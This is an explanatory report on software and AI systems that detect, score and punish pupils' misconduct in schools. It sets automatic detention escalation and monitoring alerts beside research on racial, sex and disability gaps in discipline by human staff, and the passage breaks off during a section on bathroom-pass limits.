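# AI systems with disciplinary authority over children: what goes wrong and which safeguards are needed

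## What does it mean for an AI system to discipline a child?

School discipline is the set of rules, reports and penalties with which a school responds to its pupils' conduct. Teachers and administrators once did all of this work, but many schools now use software for parts of it, including tallying conduct points, monitoring corridors, scanning messages, looking for weapons and checking essays for cheating. Some of these products use machine learning, while others follow fixed rules that a member of staff enters on a settings page. This report covers both kinds because a detention feels the same to the child either way.

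Disciplinary authority is the power to accuse a child of misconduct, decide whether it happened, or impose a penalty. A school can formally give an AI system that power, or the system can come to hold it in practice.

### One shove, five steps

Suppose a twelve-year-old boy shoves another pupil in a corridor between lessons. Five things happen before the matter is settled, though a busy teacher may do most of them in under a minute.

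The process begins with detection. A teacher sees the shove, or a camera system picks out a sudden movement and produces a flag, meaning an output that marks a child, message, sound or image as suspect. Many shoves go unnoticed, so detection already determines which children may face a penalty.

Classifying the event means naming it. The same push could be recorded as horseplay, disruption, fighting or assault, and the name often carries a severity level that limits the possible consequences. If the teacher thinks the event is serious enough, she writes an office referral, a staff member's report that sends a pupil to an administrator for discipline.

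Someone then has to determine fault, which is separate from classifying the act and means deciding who did it, whether he meant it, and whether he had a reason. For example, a camera may capture a push but miss the kick that provoked it.

Penalties range from a few lost points or a lunchtime detention to exclusionary discipline, such as suspension or expulsion, which removes a pupil from class or school. The last step is appeal, when the pupil or their parents ask someone who can reverse the decision to review it. A proper appeal also corrects the pupil's record, because a withdrawn detention can still leave an entry there.

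### Four degrees of machine authority

Software can hold more or less power at any of these steps. At the lowest level, it only informs an adult. For example, the camera system sends a clip to the deputy head, and nothing follows unless she acts. At the next level, it recommends a decision, such as "fighting, one detention", which takes effect only if she accepts it.

When a system decides unless overruled, a person must act to stop its decision rather than to approve it. Class Charts, a behaviour-tracking product from the British education company Tes, has such a feature, which Tes describes in *How to automatically upscale a detention*. A school that wants the feature asks Tes to make "not attended" the default status of every detention. If no one marks the pupil present within a set time, the software replaces the detention with a heavier one. The boy in our example could sit through his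 detention and still receive the heavier one because the supervising teacher forgot to mark him present.

At the highest degree, the system acts alone. Arbor's *Begin*, an introductory guide to a records system for British schools, gives an example. A pupil already has a level −1 incident for running inside, and a teacher logs another for not being ready to learn. Arbor then automatically logs a level −3 incident, which can deduct points and send a message home, under a rule that escalates any two level −1 incidents in a term. No adult has judged that the child did anything at level −3. The guide lists as an advantage that every pupil gets the same treatment for incidents of the same level, and as a drawback that schools cannot vary the workflow for an individual pupil, though both describe the same uniformity.

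However, a teacher, not Arbor, detected and classified both incidents, and the school chose the rule. Authority therefore depends more on the step in the process than on the product. The same program can simply record incidents that people detect, yet act alone in imposing the penalty. An automated sanction is a penalty that software imposes, or that follows from its output without independent human judgment. The definition includes the second case because a person can click "confirm" without judging anything.

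### How a system that only informs can still decide

*Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo addressed to US states and the federal education department, recommends that districts record whether they will use a system's outputs as advice or as the decision itself. Even if a system only gives advice, the memo would class it as high-risk whenever it "materially influence[s]" a high-stakes decision, and it names systems that recommend discipline as an example.

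That seems right. Adults can only judge what reaches them, so if a detector covers one corridor and not another, its coverage partly determines who gets punished. School policy can also tie a fixed consequence to a label. In Tes's Class Charts, a school can have a detention form appear every time a teacher records a given behaviour, or it can give the teacher a choice. Where the detention is compulsory, software that only suggested the label "physical aggression" would in effect be suggesting the penalty, and a teacher who accepted the label would have little left to decide.

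Urgency can have the same effect. *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns* (Ray and Boitey, 2026) recounts a 2025 case in Baltimore in which software flagged a sixteen-year-old's bag of chips as a possible weapon. A school resource officer (a police officer stationed at a school) reviewed the alert and found no threat, but the principal had already called the police, who pointed guns at the boy, Taki Allen, and handcuffed him. Officially, the system had only informed staff. The human review reached the correct answer but made no difference. This is a different failure from the careless or hurried review that critics usually worry about.

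Schools can also use information for something other than its original purpose. They monitor pupils' messages partly to find those in distress. But in a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties group, 78% of teachers at schools with monitoring software said it had helped identify pupils for discipline, while only 54% said it had connected pupils to a counsellor, therapist or social worker (Education Week, 2022).

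### The systems now in use

Two recent US surveys give most of the available adoption figures. *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (CoSN, 2026), from an association of school technology leaders, is based on 607 responses collected between January and March 2026. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), the CDT's later survey, surveyed about 800 teachers, as well as pupils and parents, on the 2024–25 school year. In the CoSN survey, 9% of districts use AI for facial recognition, while 33% of teachers in the CDT survey say their school has facial recognition cameras. Some of the gap probably comes from wording (the teachers' question also mentioned spotting irregular movements) and some from large districts employing more teachers, but teachers may also be mistaken about what their school's cameras do. All these percentages are best read as rough.

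Conduct-point apps record good and bad behaviour as points. They have the most formal authority of any system in this survey, since they can decide by default or act alone once a teacher has logged an incident. According to Tes' *Behaviour management software*, Class Charts can create detentions automatically from recorded incidents. In autumn 2025, 9,677 English state schools had Arbor, according to Bring More Data's blog on the market for school records systems (*MIS MARKET MOVES DECEMBER 2025*, 2026), but it is unknown how many had switched on automatic escalation. In the United States, ClassDojo advertises that 95% of schools use its app, but that figure covers use for messaging families as well as for points.

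Digital hall passes replace the paper slip that lets a pupil leave class. The software usually decides whether a pupil may go, unless someone overrules it. SmartPass can cap a pupil's passes per day or week, though teachers can override the cap, and it can automatically block chosen pupils from being in the hallways at the same time. Education Week (2025) described a system that puts a pupil on a waiting list if the bathroom already has as many passes out as it has stalls. In the CDT survey, 34% of teachers said their school tracked pupils' location through phones, school devices or hall passes. Digital hall passes are still spreading. *NYC schools track bathroom time with digital hall passes* (Knutsson, 2026) reported that SmartPass had arrived in New York City, and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2026) found that districts in its region were adopting them in November.

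Message monitoring scans pupils' searches, emails and documents, and normally informs staff of what it finds. Some 89% of teachers told the CDT that their school monitors pupils' online activity in some form. When CoSN asked districts more narrowly about AI tools for safety monitoring, 38% reported using them. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell such services. Ten advertised automated flagging by AI, only six advertised a human review team, and twelve said they monitor around the clock. At two companies, staff can respond to a crisis themselves, including by contacting the police at their own discretion, so an alert can bring officers to a child without anyone at the school deciding to call them.

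In most cases, video analytics also just give staff information. CoSN found that 41% of districts used AI with cameras, up from 26% a year earlier, but only 8% reported software that analyses behaviour. Audio devices listen for sounds such as gunshots or calls for help, often in bathrooms, where schools cannot put cameras. CoSN has no separate figure for these devices, but 12% of districts reported environmental sensors with AI, the nearest category.

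Weapon detection systems alert staff to a suspected gun or knife, and 36% of teachers report that their school has one. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026), a trade-press article, credits one district's system with identifying six firearms. Formally, these systems only inform staff, but the Baltimore case illustrates a complication.

Cheating detection includes remote exam proctoring and software that estimates whether a machine wrote an essay. The output is usually a score or a warning for the teacher, who makes the accusation. Laird and colleagues describe AI-text detectors as playing a growing role. The demand is understandable, since 71% of the teachers in their study said pupils' use of AI had given them the extra burden of working out whether work was the pupil's own.

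Unlike everything above, risk scores don't require an incident, because they estimate what a child might do. Most concern schooling. 61% of teachers said their school predicts outcomes such as dropping out or readiness for college, but 20% said their school or district analyses data to predict which pupils are more likely to commit a crime or an act of violence. These scores inform decisions or recommend actions. Ray and Boitey describe a Florida district that shared grades and attendance with the local police, who used them to list potential future criminals. Opposition from 30 organisations led the school board to end the agreement.

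The newest systems are language models that draft behaviour plans as recommendations for staff. Langreo (2026), in *How a School Uses AI to Address Student Behavior Problems*, interviewed Ben Tashner, associate principal of a Wisconsin middle school with about 900 pupils. Staff there describe a situation, without names, to a custom version of Google's Gemini that has the district's guide to interventions. For a boy who kept throwing food at lunch despite eight talks and a detention, the assistant might suggest how to start a conversation about other ways to get his friends' attention. Staff edit its suggestions. CoSN's categories of AI use do not include drafting behaviour plans, so it is hard to estimate how common this use is.

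The products with the most sophisticated AI mostly inform or recommend, while much simpler software issues detentions. So a safeguard that covered only machine learning would miss much of the automated punishment that already exists.

### Why children are a special case

Adults also face automated decisions, for example about credit or parking fines. Children's situation differs first because the law compels them to attend school. *Beyond the Browser* (EdTech Magazine, 2026), written by someone who has built AI tools for schools for over a decade, points out that pupils cannot opt out, easily change schools or negotiate how a system maps their movements. An adult who dislikes an employer's cameras can at least look for another job.

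Children's judgment is also immature. A twelve-year-old generally has less control over his impulses than an adult and a weaker grasp of consequences, which is one reason many countries have separate juvenile courts. Tashner thinks pupils who misbehave are often trying to communicate something and lack the skill to do it well. If so, counting incidents can be misleading. Under an escalating rule, a boy gets a harsher punishment for his second shove than for his first, though the second may only show that nobody has yet taught him what to do instead.

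A child usually needs an adult's help to contest a decision, and the adult needs to know that there is something to contest. The CDT's figures suggest that many parents are unaware of school monitoring. While 89% of teachers and 87% of pupils said their school monitors online activity, only half of parents did. A quarter of parents said their child's school did not, and another quarter were unsure.

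Finally, the records last. Arbor's escalation rule works only because the system keeps a record of the earlier incident, and in Florida the school's files reached the police. In the CDT survey, 17% of teachers said their school or district had shared pupil data, such as grades, attendance and discipline information, with immigration enforcement. *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* (Hurkadli and Stewart, 2026) notes that US federal privacy law does not require anyone to keep collection of such data to a minimum.

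### Unequal treatment and unequal effect

Software that applies the same rule to every child can still burden one group more than others. This is called disparate impact, whether or not anyone intended it. US lawyers use the term disparate treatment for intentionally treating people differently because of their group, as when an administrator, because of the pupils' race, suspends a Black pupil for a shove but only warns a white pupil.

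The detention feature in Class Charts can illustrate the difference. Two groups of pupils might each receive ten after-school detentions. The first group lives nearby and misses one, while the second depends on a bus that leaves at the final bell and misses six. The software applies the same rule to both groups, upgrading one detention in the first and six in the second. If the bus serves a neighbourhood where most families belong to one ethnic minority, the rule has a disparate impact on that minority, even if neither the school nor the vendor considered race.

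A disparity like this raises the questions of whether the school needs the rule and whether another one, such as lunchtime detentions, would serve the same purpose with less harm. It does not prove that the rule is wrong or unlawful. Software can also carry out intentional discrimination, for instance if staff set tighter hall-pass limits for pupils of one race. But a program has no motives, so investigators who look only for intent will examine the people who built and configured it, and may clear them all while leaving the six upgraded detentions in place. For that reason, the Federation of American Scientists wants districts to test high-risk systems for both disparities and intentional discrimination before buying them.

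## Who gets punished when adults decide?

The mistakes and biases of disciplinary software should be compared with those of the adults whose work it takes over. Most detailed research on those adults comes from the United States. In 2017–18, Black pupils made up 15% of American public school enrolment but received 38% of suspensions, according to Brookings' *Disciplinary referrals, teachers, and the sources of racial disciplinary disproportionalities*, in which the education researcher Jing Liu summarises three studies of a Californian district. The share of pupils who received an out-of-school suspension fell from 6.9% in 2010 to 3.8% in 2018, but the racial gap has persisted.

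That gap does not by itself prove unfair treatment. Researchers have spent decades trying to find out how much of it comes from the adults.

### How a gap can arise

*Disparities in Student Discipline by Race and Family Income* (Barrett, McEachin and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three possible reasons why some groups of pupils are punished more than others. The groups may behave differently. Adults may notice or report the same behaviour more often in one group than in another (differential selection). Administrators may also punish the same reported behaviour more harshly in one group (differential processing).

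Modest biases in reporting and in punishment multiply. Suppose a school's Black pupils shove someone ten times in total, and so do its white pupils. Staff report six of the Black pupils' shoves and four of the white pupils'. The deputy head then suspends after half of the reports about Black pupils and a quarter of those about white pupils. The Black pupils receive three suspensions and the white pupils one, for the same behaviour.

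Real figures can look much like this. *Discipline Beyond Suspensions* (Lee, Liu and Penner, 2026) studied a district of about 70,000 pupils in the American South. Black pupils made up 42% of enrolment, 62% of office referrals and 74% of out-of-school suspensions, according to a summary in FutureEd's *Research Notes*. Their share grows at each stage, as it would if both biases were at work, but also if Black pupils committed more offences and more serious ones.

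School databases can't settle the question because they record only the misbehaviour that staff report. If a teacher lets a white boy's shove pass, there is no record of it. Offence labels don't help much either, since "disruption" can mean humming or throwing a chair. Researchers can adjust for a pupil's disciplinary history, but if past teachers reported Black pupils too readily, that history contains the bias, and adjusting for it hides some of the bias they are trying to measure. Leaving the history out can overstate the bias, because some pupils do misbehave more often, and many schools require longer suspensions for repeat offences.

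Schools also differ in how harshly they punish. If Black pupils tend to attend the harsher ones, a gap appears even when each school treats Black and white pupils alike. In Louisiana, Barrett and colleagues found that differences within schools accounted for at least half of the Black–white gap in the share of pupils suspended in kindergarten and from fifth grade upwards. The rest came from differences between schools and between districts.

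### Two pupils in the same fight

When data on how pupils behaved is missing, researchers can compare pupils of different races whom a school disciplined for the same incident, such as a fight between a Black boy and a white boy. This method relies on the assumption that, over thousands of fights, neither group is systematically more to blame, which none of these studies can prove.

Barrett and colleagues used Louisiana records from 2000–01 to 2013–14. The records did not show who fought whom, so they looked for days on which a school suspended exactly two pupils for fighting, one Black and one white. The Black pupil's suspension was slightly longer on average, by about 0.05 days, or one extra day for every twenty fights. The white pupil's suspension averaged 2.9 days. Both pupils got the same length of suspension in about nine fights out of ten, while the Black pupil got the longer one in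 6.3% of fights and the white pupil in 4.6%. The gap remained among pupils with no earlier suspension. But the records included only suspended pupils, so the analysis missed fights in which a school suspended one pupil and let the other off.

North Carolina's records avoid that problem because they include referrals that led to no suspension and identify everyone in an incident. In *Equal Time for Equal Crime?*, Shi and Zhu used the 2008–2018 records to study all kinds of misconduct, not just fights. When one Black and one white pupil were in the same incident, the Black pupil was 0.4 percentage points more likely to be suspended, and the suspension was 0.05 days longer on average. These gaps equal about 6% and 12% of the overall differences between referred Black and white pupils. After Shi and Zhu adjusted for past referrals and for characteristics such as poverty and disability, the difference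 in length remained statistically significant, but the difference in the chance of suspension did not.

They then followed the same Black pupils across several incidents. A pupil's suspension, relative to the other participant's, was 0.07 days longer when the other participant was white than when that participant was Black. Comparing each pupil with himself or herself addresses the objection that the Black pupils in mixed incidents might be unusually aggressive.

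The gap in California was larger. Liu reports in the Brookings summary that Black pupils were about two percentage points more likely to be suspended than white pupils in the same incident with the same disciplinary history. The suspension rate for white pupils was 2.6%, so the rate for Black pupils was nearly twice as high.

Lee and colleagues asked what white pupils receive instead. Their data cover 2022–2024 and list 47 possible consequences, from a conference with an administrator to a report to a school resource officer. Across all offences, pupils referred for breaking the same rule in the same school and year received similar penalties regardless of race. The exception was fighting, for which Black pupils were 3.6 percentage points more likely to get an out-of-school suspension.

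When Black and white pupils were in the same fight, Black pupils were 2.5 percentage points more likely to receive an out-of-school suspension. White pupils were more likely to lose privileges, such as a classroom treat, as their harshest penalty. The school was also 0.5 points more likely to report Black pupils to the resource officer, nearly three times the white rate. Both gaps are statistically significant only at p < 0.1, a looser standard than researchers usually want, and reports to officers were rare, so the "three times" estimate is shaky.

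The evidence that most complicates this method comes from Washington State. Raze and Waddell (2024), in *Does the salience of race mitigate gaps in disciplinary outcomes?*, found no significant difference in punishment between white boys and boys of colour in the same fight. But across separate fights, high-school boys of colour who fought each other were suspended for two-thirds of a day longer than white boys who fought each other. Boys of colour who fought a white boy got about the same punishment as boys in all-white fights.

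Raze and Waddell suggest that administrators take more care to be even-handed when they deal with a Black pupil and a white pupil over the same incident. If so, same-incident studies measure bias where it is smallest. Alternatively, fights among boys of colour may have been more serious in some way the records miss. Washington's definition of the offence excludes minor tussles and any injury needing professional medical care, which limits how much the fights could have differed in seriousness but does not rule out a difference.

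The cleanest comparisons show gaps ranging from nothing detectable to a couple of percentage points, but they cover an unusual set of incidents. In North Carolina, incidents involving one Black and one white pupil were about 2% of all infractions involving either group. The same-incident studies therefore don't show that 0.05 days is the total effect of bias on a Black child's schooling, or that bias explains the rest of the gap.

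### A few teachers, many referrals

All of those comparisons begin after someone has reported the pupils. *Troublemakers?* (Liu, Penner and Gao, 2023) examines the reporting itself, using 75,229 referrals by classroom teachers in the Californian district between 2016–17 and 2019–20. Only about a third of teachers made any referral in a given year, and half of those made fewer than five. The top 5% of referring teachers, who were 1.7% of all teachers and numbered fewer than 80 over the four years, wrote 34.8% of the referrals. They averaged about 48 each a year, or one every four school days.

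Including the most frequent referrers roughly doubled the racial gap. Among pupils with at least one referral, Black pupils received 1.6 more referrals than white pupils when the researchers left those referrers out, and 3.4 more with them included. Defiance, disruption and non-violent offences against other people made up more than half of the larger gap.

These teachers were not necessarily more prejudiced than their colleagues, because a teacher who writes ten times as many referrals with the same skew adds ten times as much to the gap. Their classes also had a higher share of Black pupils (12%, compared with 7% in the district), but this explains only part of the imbalance, since 27% of the pupils they referred were Black. Frequent referrers were more often white, new to teaching and working in middle schools. Their small number is encouraging in one respect, because a district could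 offer extra training and support to 80 teachers far more easily than to thousands.

The effect on suspensions was much weaker. Only 4% of referrals led to a suspension, and adding the top referrers widened the suspension gap from about 0.15 to 0.17 per pupil. Administrators apparently discounted many of the complaints. But the referrals remain in the pupils' files, so they could still affect any model that a company trains on those files.

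Defiance may produce a larger gap than truancy because a teacher can check a register to see whether a pupil was absent, but has to interpret a tone of voice. Shi and Zhu found something similar among administrators. They called an offence subjective if district codes allowed a wide range of penalties for it, as with insubordination. For those offences, Black pupils were 0.5 percentage points more likely than white pupils in the same incident to be suspended, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.1 for offences with a narrow range. But the estimated gap in suspension length was nearly the same for both kinds of offence, at 0.055 days for subjective offences and 0.06 for the others, and only the first was statistically significant.

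Lee and colleagues' finding about fights doesn't fit this pattern well, because fighting is usually considered one of the more objective offences. They suggest that administrators may use their discretion differently from teachers. Administrators certainly have plenty of discretion. In the district studied, 11% of referrals for the least serious class of offence ended in an out-of-school suspension, while 19% of those for the most serious class ended in nothing harsher than guidance, such as a talk with an administrator.

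### Experiments that hold behaviour constant

To avoid the problem of unseen behaviour, experimenters show every teacher the same invented misconduct and change only the child's apparent race.

In *Two strikes* (2015), Jason Okonofua and Jennifer Eberhardt, then both at Stanford University, had teachers read written records about a boy who had misbehaved twice, once through insubordination and once by disturbing the class. Some records named him Darnell or Deshawn and others Jake or Greg, according to Mother Jones' *Just How Racist Are Schoolteachers?* (2015). A racial difference in how severely teachers wanted to discipline the boy emerged after the second incident. In a follow-up experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Discipline Gap*, the researchers also asked teachers whether the two incidents formed a pattern and whether they could imagine suspending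 the boy one day. Teachers more readily saw a pattern, and a future suspension, when the name was stereotypically Black. The bias therefore grew as a record built up, which a study of single incidents could miss.

Gilliam, Maupin and colleagues (2016), in *Do Early Educators' Implicit Biases Regarding Sex and Race Relate to Behavior Expectations*, studied where adults look when they watch for misbehaviour, before any decision to punish. They recruited 135 people, mostly preschool teachers, at a conference and kept data from 132. Participants watched twelve 30-second clips of young children and pressed a key whenever they saw behaviour that might become a problem. None of the clips contained challenging behaviour. Eye tracking showed that participants spent longer looking at the Black children, especially the Black boy. When the researchers asked which child had needed most attention, 42%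 chose the Black boy and 34% chose the white boy.

The estimated size of the gaze effect varies with the statistical method, from 0.57 standard deviations in one analysis to 1.33 in another. The main clips also used only one child of each race and sex, so something about that particular boy, such as how much he moved, could have drawn people's eyes.

In the second half of the same study, however, participants read about a disruptive four-year-old called DeShawn, Jake, Latoya or Emily. They were no more likely to recommend suspending or expelling the Black children, and they rated the white children's behaviour as slightly more severe, though the difference was not statistically significant. Gilliam and colleagues think teachers may expect worse behaviour from Black children and so judge the same act less severely. They may be right, but their explanation is hard to refute because it would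 fit either harsher or milder ratings. The study's evidence on how adults punish children is weaker than its evidence on where they look.

*Double Jeopardy* (Owens, 2022) used video instead of written descriptions and a much larger sample of 1,339 teachers in 295 schools. Teenage actors performed the same scene, in which a boy arrives late during a test, lets the door slam, and slams it again when the teacher objects (ScienceBlog, *Black Boys Face Double Jeopardy at School*). Teachers were 6.6 percentage points more likely to say they would send the boy to the office if he was Black than if he was white (*Journal of Blacks in Higher Education*, *Racial Disparities in School Discipline*, 2023). Teachers in schools with many minority pupils also tended to blame boys of every race more. Black boys disproportionately attend these schools, so teachers tend to judge them more harshly both because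 of their race and because of the school they attend.

In an experiment reported in *School deferred* (Jarvis and Okonofua, 2021), principals endorsed more severe discipline for Black pupils than for white ones, in large part because they more often labelled the Black pupils troublemakers.

These experiments show that race can change an adult's judgment when the behaviour is the same. They don't show how much of the national gap this explains, because teachers may have more or less patience with a real pupil they have taught all year than with an imaginary one. The bias also seems to be reducible, at least in hypothetical cases. Okonofua, Perez and Darling-Hammond (2020), in *When policy and psychology meet*, presented similar cases to 489 teachers across two experiments and found that combining policy and psychological measures narrowed the racial difference in their decisions.

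### The case that behaviour explains the gap

The best-known argument that bias does not explain racial gaps in school discipline comes from a 2014 study by Wright and colleagues. They used a large federal survey that followed American children who started kindergarten in 1998. The survey asked teachers about the children's misbehaviour in kindergarten, first grade and third grade. By eighth grade, Black pupils were more likely than white pupils to have been suspended, but the gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the earlier problem behaviour.

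If that is correct, schools were mostly responding to conduct that had been visible years earlier, and programmes to correct administrators' bias would not address the cause. The US Department of Education cited research from this survey when it withdrew Obama-era guidance on school discipline at the end of 2018, according to Education Research Report's *Prior Problem Behaviors Do Not Account for the Racial Suspension Gap* (2020).

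That page reprints the abstract of a 2020 reanalysis by Huang, who used the same public data and concluded that the original result came mainly from sample selection bias. On Huang's account, the gap disappeared because the children who remained in the analysis were not representative of those who began the survey. Huang published the code so that others could check the work. The reanalysis seriously weakens the claim that prior behaviour explains the whole gap, though prior behaviour may still explain part of it.

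Teachers' ratings of behaviour may also be biased. Some of the experiments suggest that teachers see the same restlessness as worse in a Black child, and if so, adjusting for their ratings removes the effect of bias along with the effect of behaviour. Owens and McLanahan tried to limit this problem in *Unpacking the Drivers of Racial Disparities in School Suspension and Expulsion*, which uses parents' reports as well as teachers' and measures behaviour when children start kindergarten, before most have had any formal discipline. They attribute 46% of the Black–white gap in suspension and expulsion to different treatment and support of children who behaved similarly. Differences between the children's schools accounted for about 21%, and differences in behaviour for 9%, according to JBHE's *Racial Disparities in School Discipline Have Little to Do With Different Student Behavior*.

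Those numbers cover children aged five to nine and leave about a quarter of the gap unexplained. Behaviour at five predicts behaviour at nine imperfectly, and behaviour at fourteen less well, so 9% is probably too low for teenagers. Poverty, stress and exposure to violence affect how children act, and American children do not experience them equally. Behaviour, strict schools and biased decisions probably all contribute, but nobody seems to have a dependable figure for each.

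### Sex and disability

Race has received most of the attention, but boys and disabled pupils are also punished disproportionately. In 2013–14, American schools gave out-of-school suspensions to 18% of Black boys, 10% of Black girls, 5% of white boys and 2% of white girls, according to federal figures quoted by Barrett and colleagues. Black girls were twice as likely as white boys to be suspended, which an analysis by sex alone would not show.

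The Louisiana researchers found that almost all of the difference between the sexes arose within schools, because boys and girls mostly attend the same ones. Strict schools therefore can't explain the difference, which leaves some mixture of how boys behave and how adults respond. The same-incident studies of race do not measure that mixture. Gilliam and colleagues' eye-tracking result is only weak evidence of bias against boys, since the extra attention to boys in general disappeared in their more conservative analysis.

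Pupils in special education made up 13% of enrolment in the district Lee and colleagues studied, but 18% of the pupils whom staff referred. In Louisiana, pupils with disabilities were more likely to be suspended, even after Barrett and colleagues adjusted for race, poverty, sex and test scores.

Equal punishment for the same act is the wrong benchmark for disabled pupils. Federal rules protect pupils from punishment for behaviour that their disability causes. If a boy with a severe impulse disorder and a boy without one both shout in class, giving them the same detention may be unfair. Comparing punishments for the same incident would show no gap, so it would not reveal the problem.

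### What suspension does to pupils and their classmates

Suspended pupils get lower marks, drop out more and have more trouble with the law, but this might have happened without the suspension. To show that school discipline causes some of the harm, researchers need to compare similar children who face different disciplinary regimes for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

Bacher-Hicks, Billings and Deming found such a case when Charlotte, North Carolina, redrew its school boundaries, sending children from similar neighbourhoods to different middle schools. Shi and Zhu summarise the 2019 version of the results. Children assigned to middle schools that averaged 0.38 more days of suspension per pupil were 15% more likely to drop out, 11% less likely to attend a four-year college and 20% more likely ever to go to prison or jail as adults. (These are relative changes, not percentage points.)

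This is the strongest evidence that harsh school discipline does lasting damage, but it concerns strict schools rather than individual suspensions. A school that suspends freely may have other practices that hurt its pupils, and some of the harmed children may never have been suspended. Dividing the 0.05-day gap from the same-incident studies by 0.38 therefore would not give a valid estimate of how many extra prison terms biased principals cause.

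Suspension is also meant to protect other people in the classroom. A child who hits others or regularly stops lessons harms everyone else in the room, and the school has a duty to them too. Raze and Waddell cite work by Carrell and Hoekstra, by Kinsler, and by Pope and Zuo to support the view that discipline can reduce the harm disruptive pupils do to their classmates. Barrett and colleagues note that researchers have studied these effects less than the effects on the suspended child, so a policy based only on the better-studied effects would tend to undervalue order.

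How teachers discipline pupils also seems to matter. Liu, Penner and Gao describe a North Carolina study by Holt and colleagues in which more punitive teachers, those who wrote more referrals for subjective offences, worsened academic and behavioural outcomes even for pupils they never referred. Sending out a boy who is hurting people may still protect a class, although sending pupils out for their tone of voice may make it worse.

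## How is good conduct turned into a score?

A teacher can report a pupil for defiance without defining it, but whoever sets up a conduct score has to define misconduct, because software can only add up what someone has set it to count. The vendor usually decides what the product can record, and a member of staff fills in the numbers.

Suppose a school gives every pupil 100 points at the start of term. It deducts 2 points for each late arrival, 5 for each minute over the hall-pass limit and 10 for each alert from its monitoring software. For a pupil with L late arrivals, M minutes over the limit and A alerts, the score is:

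100 − 2L − 5M − 10A

A girl with a bladder condition gets back from the bathroom one minute late eight times in a term and loses 40 of her 100 points. A boy who is always punctual but bullies his classmates where no adult or camera can see him keeps all 100.

The school's scoring system treats a weak bladder as worse than bullying because of several choices that probably looked like technical details at the time. Presumably nobody at the school holds that view.

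### The choices behind the number

The school records lateness, corridor time and alerts, most likely because its software already logs them. It has no record of who sat with the new pupil at lunch. The available data therefore determines which parts of a child's conduct count. Class Charts' *How to change behaviour settings* also describes an option that turns off negative behaviours, so that staff can only record good ones. Whether children should carry a running tally of their failings is a serious question about punishment, and a school can decide it by changing a software setting.

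A company that trains a model to predict misconduct has to choose a label, meaning the entry in the records that will stand for misconduct. This choice determines whose judgment counts, because office referrals show what teachers decided to report, while suspensions show what administrators decided to punish that way.

Weights determine how much each kind of behaviour counts relative to the others. In the example, two minutes over the limit count as much as one alert, whether the alert concerned a swear word or a threat. A school featured in the Department for Education's *Set up a centralised system to record, monitor and reward pupil behaviour* awards 5 points for outstanding behaviour and 2 for good behaviour, and gives negative points for poor behaviour. If a school adds these together, one outstanding act cancels five one-point offences. People disagree about whether good deeds should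 cancel bad ones, and Class Charts has a setting that controls whether bad behaviour reduces the points a pupil can spend.

Someone then has to choose a threshold. Blackbaud's *Conduct Infraction Thresholds*, a help page for a school records system, gives the example of a pupil who reaches 15 conduct points. The software assigns a new infraction, "15 Conduct Points Reached", and the school can attach an after-school suspension to it. If the pupil has already served a detention for each earlier infraction, the suspension punishes the same acts again.

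The counting period determines how long an incident counts against a child. Class Charts' *How to create an Intelligence Event* explains that a school sets how many points or incidents trigger an action and the period within which they must occur. According to Class Charts' *Delayed intelligence events*, the school can also delay the action until the end of the day, week, month or school year. The action can be a detention or, for a pupil with no negatives that month, extra points.

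Small changes of this kind transform the girl's term:

| Rule | Girl's lowest score | Boy's lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 60 | 100 |
| 1 point per extra minute instead of 5 | 92 | 100 |
| Scores return to 100 every week, and she overruns twice a week | 90 | 100 |
| One minute's grace on every pass | 100 | 100 |

However, no set of deductions puts the boy below the girl. His three counts are all zero, so he scores 100 whatever the weights are. To rank him below her, the school would have to record something other than these three counts.

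### Proxies and construct validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) points out that many computer systems are supposed to measure qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness. Social scientists call such a quality a construct. Good conduct is a construct, and the 100-point score is a proxy for it, which means a measurable quantity that people use in its place.

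Construct validity is how well a measurement captures what it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is always a matter of degree, and they break it into several tests. Three are especially useful here: whether the measure covers the whole construct, whether it accidentally picks up something else, and whether it agrees with other measures that people have good reason to trust.

One of their examples comes from American healthcare. Some hospital programmes offer extra help to patients with the greatest needs, and many of the models that select them use cost of care as a proxy for need. But cost also depends on access to care, and Black patients had very different past costs from white patients with comparable needs. Only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. A model like this could predict costs perfectly and still select the wrong patients.

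They also describe a New York teacher whose official effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teachers rarely change that much in a year, so the swing suggests that the score was a poor measure of effectiveness. The girl's score would be similarly unstable. If her school moved her lessons to a room beside the bathrooms, she might go from 60 to 100 without behaving any differently.

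Better measurement can't settle every dispute, though. Two teachers may disagree about whether a good pupil walks the corridors in silence. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should debate such values openly rather than hide them in mathematics, where those affected have more trouble finding them.

### Do points measure good behaviour?

DiGiacomo et al. (2022) explain in *How students and principals understand ClassDojo* that teachers using the app decide what counts as good. A child might gain points for raising a hand and lose them for going to the bathroom out of turn. The total therefore reflects the teacher's preferences and, presumably, how often the teacher remembers to use the app.

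A child's score can also reflect what the parents do. Greenhalgh, an education researcher whose child attended a school that used ClassDojo, objected when the school let parents "literally buy good behavior points" by joining the parent-teacher association. In *ClassDojo and educational 'accomplishment'*, Greenhalgh also questioned the app's weekly email to parents, in which a number of points is part of the answer to "What did your child accomplish this week?"

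The Australian researcher Jamie Manolev told EducationHQ that the app frames all behaviour as either good or bad and takes no account of why it happened or of cultural differences. His team interviewed only seven teachers, but the interviews suggested that using the app had narrowed how teachers handled behaviour.

A school-wide threshold compares children in different classrooms by their points. Points are a poor basis for that comparison, though they seem a reasonable record of what one teacher noticed and wanted to encourage.

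### Do minutes out of class measure misconduct?

SmartPass advertises a digital record of missed class time, which minutes out of class measure almost directly. But the company also quotes praise on its website for the product as a "student accountability system", and minutes are much worse evidence of wrongdoing. The log can look the same whether pupils need frequent bathroom breaks for medical reasons or want to avoid class or meet friends, all of which happen according to the company's blog.

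Schools set fixed limits on bathroom breaks. Education Week (2025) described a district where a bathroom pass lasts seven minutes. Campus ID News reports that pupils at Fresno High in California get two seven-minute breaks a day and can lose future bathroom privileges if they overrun.

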